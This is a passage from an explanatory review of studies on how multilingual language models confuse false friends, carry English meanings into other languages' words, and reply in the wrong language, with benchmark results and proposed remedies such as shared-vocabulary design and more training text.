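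Models also did well on Middle English, which has far less surviving text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), all but one model scored above 95% on the senses of nouns, and the best scored above 99%. A postgraduate student of Middle English scored 93% and a professor 99%.

Gemma 4 scored 93.4% on the modern English test of word senses and 58.0% on the Arabic–Hebrew test of false friends. Reasoning doesn't explain the gap, since Philippov and colleagues measured 92.4% with Gemma's reasoning switched off. But the English test supplied a list of meanings that always included a right one, whereas SemCog Bench required the model to notice an error without a list. This difference could account for much of the gap, and the change of languages for the rest. A fairer comparison would plant wrong words in English sentences and ask the same three-way question.

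### The newest models

No published false-friend test seems to cover models released in the second half of 2026. SemCog Bench also leaves out Claude and Gemini, two of the three leading model families on English word senses. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o, so further improvement is plausible, and the errors of earlier models don't show that the newest ones still fail.

It is also unclear how much reasoning would help. On English word senses, Philippov and colleagues found that more reasoning raised the small GPT-5 Nano from 77.0% to 84.3% but added only 0.6 points for GPT-5.5, which had little room to improve. The best models have much more room to improve on false friends. Liang and colleagues have released their data and code, so other researchers could test newer models on the same questions with reasoning on and off.

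## Why do models mix up meanings across languages, and what does it mean for users?

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into units called tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Most multilingual models use one vocabulary of tokens for all their languages, so if *pagi* is a single token, it has the same embedding in Indonesian, where it means "morning", and in Tagalog, where it means "stingray". The model can separate the two meanings only in its later layers, which combine the embedding with information from the surrounding words.

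Tanwar and colleagues measured how much the tokens of false friends overlap in the five models they tested. They divided the number of tokens two words shared by the number of distinct tokens in the pair. False friends averaged 0.32 for English–German, 0.37 for English–French and 0.40 for English–Spanish, compared with less than 0.03 for translations with different spellings. True cognates averaged less than false friends in all three language pairs, with a slight difference for English–German (0.30 against 0.32) and a large one for English–Spanish (0.22 against 0.40). A large overlap therefore doesn't indicate to a model that two words mean the same thing.

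### Training models with and without shared words

To find out what sharing does, researchers have to train models in which they control it. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues did this for Dutch and English in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026). They listed 2,806 "friends" (cognates and loanwords such as *winter*) and 511 false friends such as *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch. Then they trained four small models on about 400 million tokens of text, three quarters of it Dutch. The first model had one embedding for each word form that occurs in both languages. The second shared embeddings only for friends, the third only for false friends, and the fourth only for names and punctuation.

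They tested the models on sentences from studies of bilingual readers. One Dutch sentence begins *De beelden van de* ("The images of the") and continues either with *brand* or with *kogel*, "bullet", which doesn't exist in English. For each word they calculated the surprisal, which is low when the model expects the word:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

Bilingual people usually read cognates faster than other words, and they read false friends more slowly or at the same speed. In the two models that shared false friends, words like *brand* were less surprising than control words like *kogel*, the opposite of what we would expect if a second meaning interfered with a model's predictions. The regression estimates imply that these models gave a false friend about six times the probability of its control, on average. When models shared cognates, they gave a cognate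 about twice the probability of its control. Without sharing, neither kind of word differed significantly from its controls.

Škrjanec and colleagues attribute the advantage of false friends mainly to frequency, since a shared embedding is trained on both languages. Once they accounted for how often each word occurred in Dutch and English, the advantage shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence for their explanation, but it is not conclusive because the control words never occur in English. In these data, "frequent in English" and "false friend" are therefore almost the same property, and a regression can hardly separate their effects.

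The sentences also gave few clues to the missing word, so the test showed whether a model predicted a certain spelling, not which meaning it associated with that spelling. Still, the frequency effect might help explain the StingrayBench results. If frequent use in Indonesian also makes a model more likely to predict *pagi* in Tagalog sentences, the model will assign *Ako ay masaya ngayong pagi* a higher probability than it should. Škrjanec and colleagues didn't test this, and their models were tiny by current standards.

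### Does a shared vocabulary do more good than harm?

In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) argued for sharing tokens between languages. They trained 24 small models, four for each pairing of English with another language. Within each pairing, the models shared different sets of the tokens found in both languages: all of them, the half closest in meaning, the half furthest apart in meaning, or none. The researchers then trained each model on a task using English examples and tested it in its other language. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would get about a third right.

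| Second language | All shared | Closest in meaning shared | Furthest in meaning shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, what the models learned in English barely carried over to other languages. Sharing only the tokens with different meanings still helped in every language. Tokens with similar meanings made up only 10% to 20% of the text, but they helped more relative to their number.

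But with some languages, sharing tokens also pulled unrelated meanings together. Kallini and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of the tokens. With Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, the models that shared only tokens of unlike meaning represented those tokens as more similar across the two languages than tokens that meant the same. This didn't happen with Spanish or German, perhaps because the surrounding text is more informative when the languages are close. That seems to conflict with the suggestion by Cahyawijaya and colleagues that Indonesian–Malay is hard because the two languages are similar, although English and Spanish are much less alike than Indonesian and Malay.

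Neither of the tasks in *False Friends Are Not Foes* directly tests false friends. A model could gain 30 points on sentence reasoning from a shared vocabulary and still misread *pagi*. The "unlike" half also contains many accidental matches between common words and pieces of words, so the experiment shows less about false friends than the title implies. The results are still strong evidence against splitting up vocabularies in general.

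Shared tokens can't be the whole cause. Arabic and Hebrew have different alphabets, so *kharif* and *horef* share no letters in ordinary writing, yet the best model in the Arabic–Hebrew test got about two in five false-friend questions wrong.

### English meanings in other languages' words

Models also carry meanings between words that look nothing alike. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag give the example of French *cravate*, which means "necktie". The English word *tie* can also mean something used to fasten things. When Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) was asked to list meanings of *cravate*, it included "thin cord" and wrote a French sentence about trees tied up with *cravates*, which a French reader would take to mean neckties.

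Other examples involve different scripts. Claude Sonnet 4 used 火柴, the Chinese word for a matchstick, to mean a football match. GPT-4o mini wrote about cherry trees blossoming at the 銀行, a Japanese word that means "bank" only in the financial sense. These errors probably arise because the models link words to their translations. Having learned that 火柴 corresponds to *match*, the model also gives it other meanings of *match*.

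To measure this, Badanin and colleagues took 100 English words with many meanings, such as *head*, *line* and *key*, and had GPT-4o translate each into nine languages. They then asked 16 models, in the language of each translation, for five distinct meanings of the translated word and three example sentences for each meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each meaning with a dictionary entry in that language and accepted or rejected it. The rejection rate ranged from 20% for Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model, to 41% for Llama 3.1. All but two models were below 30%.

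Badanin and colleagues deliberately chose a fixed number of meanings as a stress test, and they present these rates as a way of ranking models. A word like *cravate* doesn't have five meanings, so even a perfect speaker of French would have to invent some. The figures therefore don't mean that a fifth or more of what the models ordinarily write is wrong. Oddly, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 did slightly better than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which may reflect the task more than the models' command of nine languages. A model could also lower its rate by splitting one genuine meaning into several similar ones.

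The judging adds more uncertainty, because Gemini agreed with native speakers on 77% of its verdicts. If people also rejected about a quarter of the meanings, a judge that accepted everything would have done nearly as well. Four judge models ranked the 16 models in almost the same order, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Differences between languages are less reliable. Every model did far worse in Spanish than in Italian, but incomplete Spanish dictionary entries would lower scores just as poor Spanish would.

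A model could also have invented a rejected meaning without drawing on English. To check, Badanin and colleagues translated the rejected meanings from Llama models into English and found that about 70% matched entries in an English dictionary. This supports the idea that English was the source, but Llama models are known for their heavily English training data, so the figure might be lower for other models. The test words were also chosen for their many English meanings, so some inventions would match an entry by chance. The true share is probably below 70%, though the *cravate* and 火柴 examples are hard to explain without English.

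### Malay questions, Indonesian answers

For users, the best-known mix-up between similar languages is getting Indonesian answers to Malay questions, which Nomoto described in 2023 in *Issues Surrounding the Use of ChatGPT in Similar Languages*. A Malaysian reader can follow much of such an answer, but words like *polisi* will mislead them, and they can't use the text in a letter or a school essay without editing it first.

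The ChatGPT of 2023 is long out of date, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) provides some newer evidence. In this joint exercise, government AI safety institutes and similar bodies tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with translated prompts in ten languages. The models usually understood standard Malay, but in several cases their replies to clearly Malay prompts drifted into Indonesian, English or even Japanese. The problem was therefore not limited to ChatGPT, though Vij and colleagues give no rate for it. Both models are also old by now, so current chatbots may not do the same.

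Cahyawijaya and colleagues link this behaviour to false friends. They argue that models lack a basic grasp of meaning across languages, and that this problem extends to favouring certain languages, which leads models to answer in the wrong language and misrepresent what users meant. They add that serving speakers of languages with less data poorly could reinforce hierarchies between languages and marginalise those speakers.

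Other evidence supports the concern about unequal service. One of the models in the safety exercise replied in English to more than three quarters of the prompts in Telugu, a major language of southern India. In *MyCulture* (2025), a test of knowledge about Malaysian culture, models did significantly better with prompts in English or Chinese than in Malay.

The link to false friends is weaker, because understanding a question and choosing the language of the answer are separate abilities. A model can understand every word of a Malay question and still reply in Indonesian. StingrayBench can't detect that failure, because the model answers only with a letter or "yes" or "no".

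StingrayBench is a multiple-choice test, so it does not measure harm in translation, medicine or law. It contains no patients' questions or contracts, and it does not estimate how often a false friend would cause a serious mistake in one. Its hardest sentences are also ones that a fluent speaker would hardly ever write. A Filipino writing about a stingray would usually mention fish or water, which gives a model much more context.

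Of the ways people use models, asking one to check a text is the closest to the test. An Indonesian writing to a Malaysian company may use an Indonesian word that means something else in Malay. If the model marks the sentence as correct, it has missed the kind of error the user wanted it to catch. The results matter most directly to language learners and translators who check their drafts this way.

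Older evidence on translation is more encouraging. According to Badanin and colleagues, Iyer and co-authors found in 2023 that very large models usually chose the right meaning when translating ambiguous English words into five languages, and matched or beat the best translation systems. Those words were ambiguous within English, so the result doesn't settle how models translate false friends.

### What helps?

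The simplest remedy is to name the language in the prompt. Vij and colleagues suggest ending Malay prompts with *Sila jawab dalam Bahasa Melayu*, "Please respond in Malay", to keep out Indonesian and English. They propose this for later exercises and haven't reported testing it. Naming the language should help get the reply in the right language, and it is essential when a sentence could be either Malay or Indonesian. But it clearly isn't enough to prevent mistakes about what a word means. Tanwar and colleagues named both languages in their prompts, and most of the small models they tested still took false friends for words with the same meaning.

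There is better evidence for giving context, which helped the stronger models in the Arabic–Hebrew test. The Dutch–English models also represented the text before a word quite differently in the two languages, so information about which language they were reading was available to them. A user who wants to know what *pagi* means will probably get a better answer by pasting in the whole sentence than by asking about the word alone.

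Developers can also train models on more text in the weaker language. In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025) studied what helps models distinguish word meanings in languages for which they have had no practice questions. They took models already trained on text in many languages and trained them further on Word-in-Context questions, which ask whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Some models were trained on questions in one language and others on questions in many.

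Training on questions in many languages at first seemed to help on some of the tests, but the mixed set had about 122,000 questions and the English set only 15,000. Goworek and Dubossarsky therefore cut both sets to 8,750 questions and tested the models only on languages left out of this training. For XLM-R, the model they examined most closely, training on English alone then gave higher accuracy in all six comparisons, which covered German, French, Hindi and Chinese, by 0.1 to 5.1 points. They attribute the mixed set's earlier advantage to its size and suggest that the English questions were better made.

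On most of the tests, accuracy was higher for languages in which the model had seen more text during its original training. This suggests that, for Malay or Tagalog, collecting more and better text in the language itself would help more than adding other languages to the mix. But the evidence is a correlation, because Goworek and Dubossarsky couldn't retrain the models with more or less text. Most of their models were also older ones that analyse text but don't write it, and the one chatbot-style model, Llama 3, gained more from mixed-language practice than the others did.

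More training text may not be enough for very similar languages, since the 2024 models did worse on Indonesian–Malay than on Indonesian–Tagalog despite being trained on more Malay than Tagalog. A more targeted approach would be to give each false friend a separate embedding in each language. Škrjanec and colleagues did this in two of their models, and each word's Dutch and English representations moved further apart. But they had to compile the word list by hand for a single pair of languages, and they didn't test whether the models interpreted the words more accurately.
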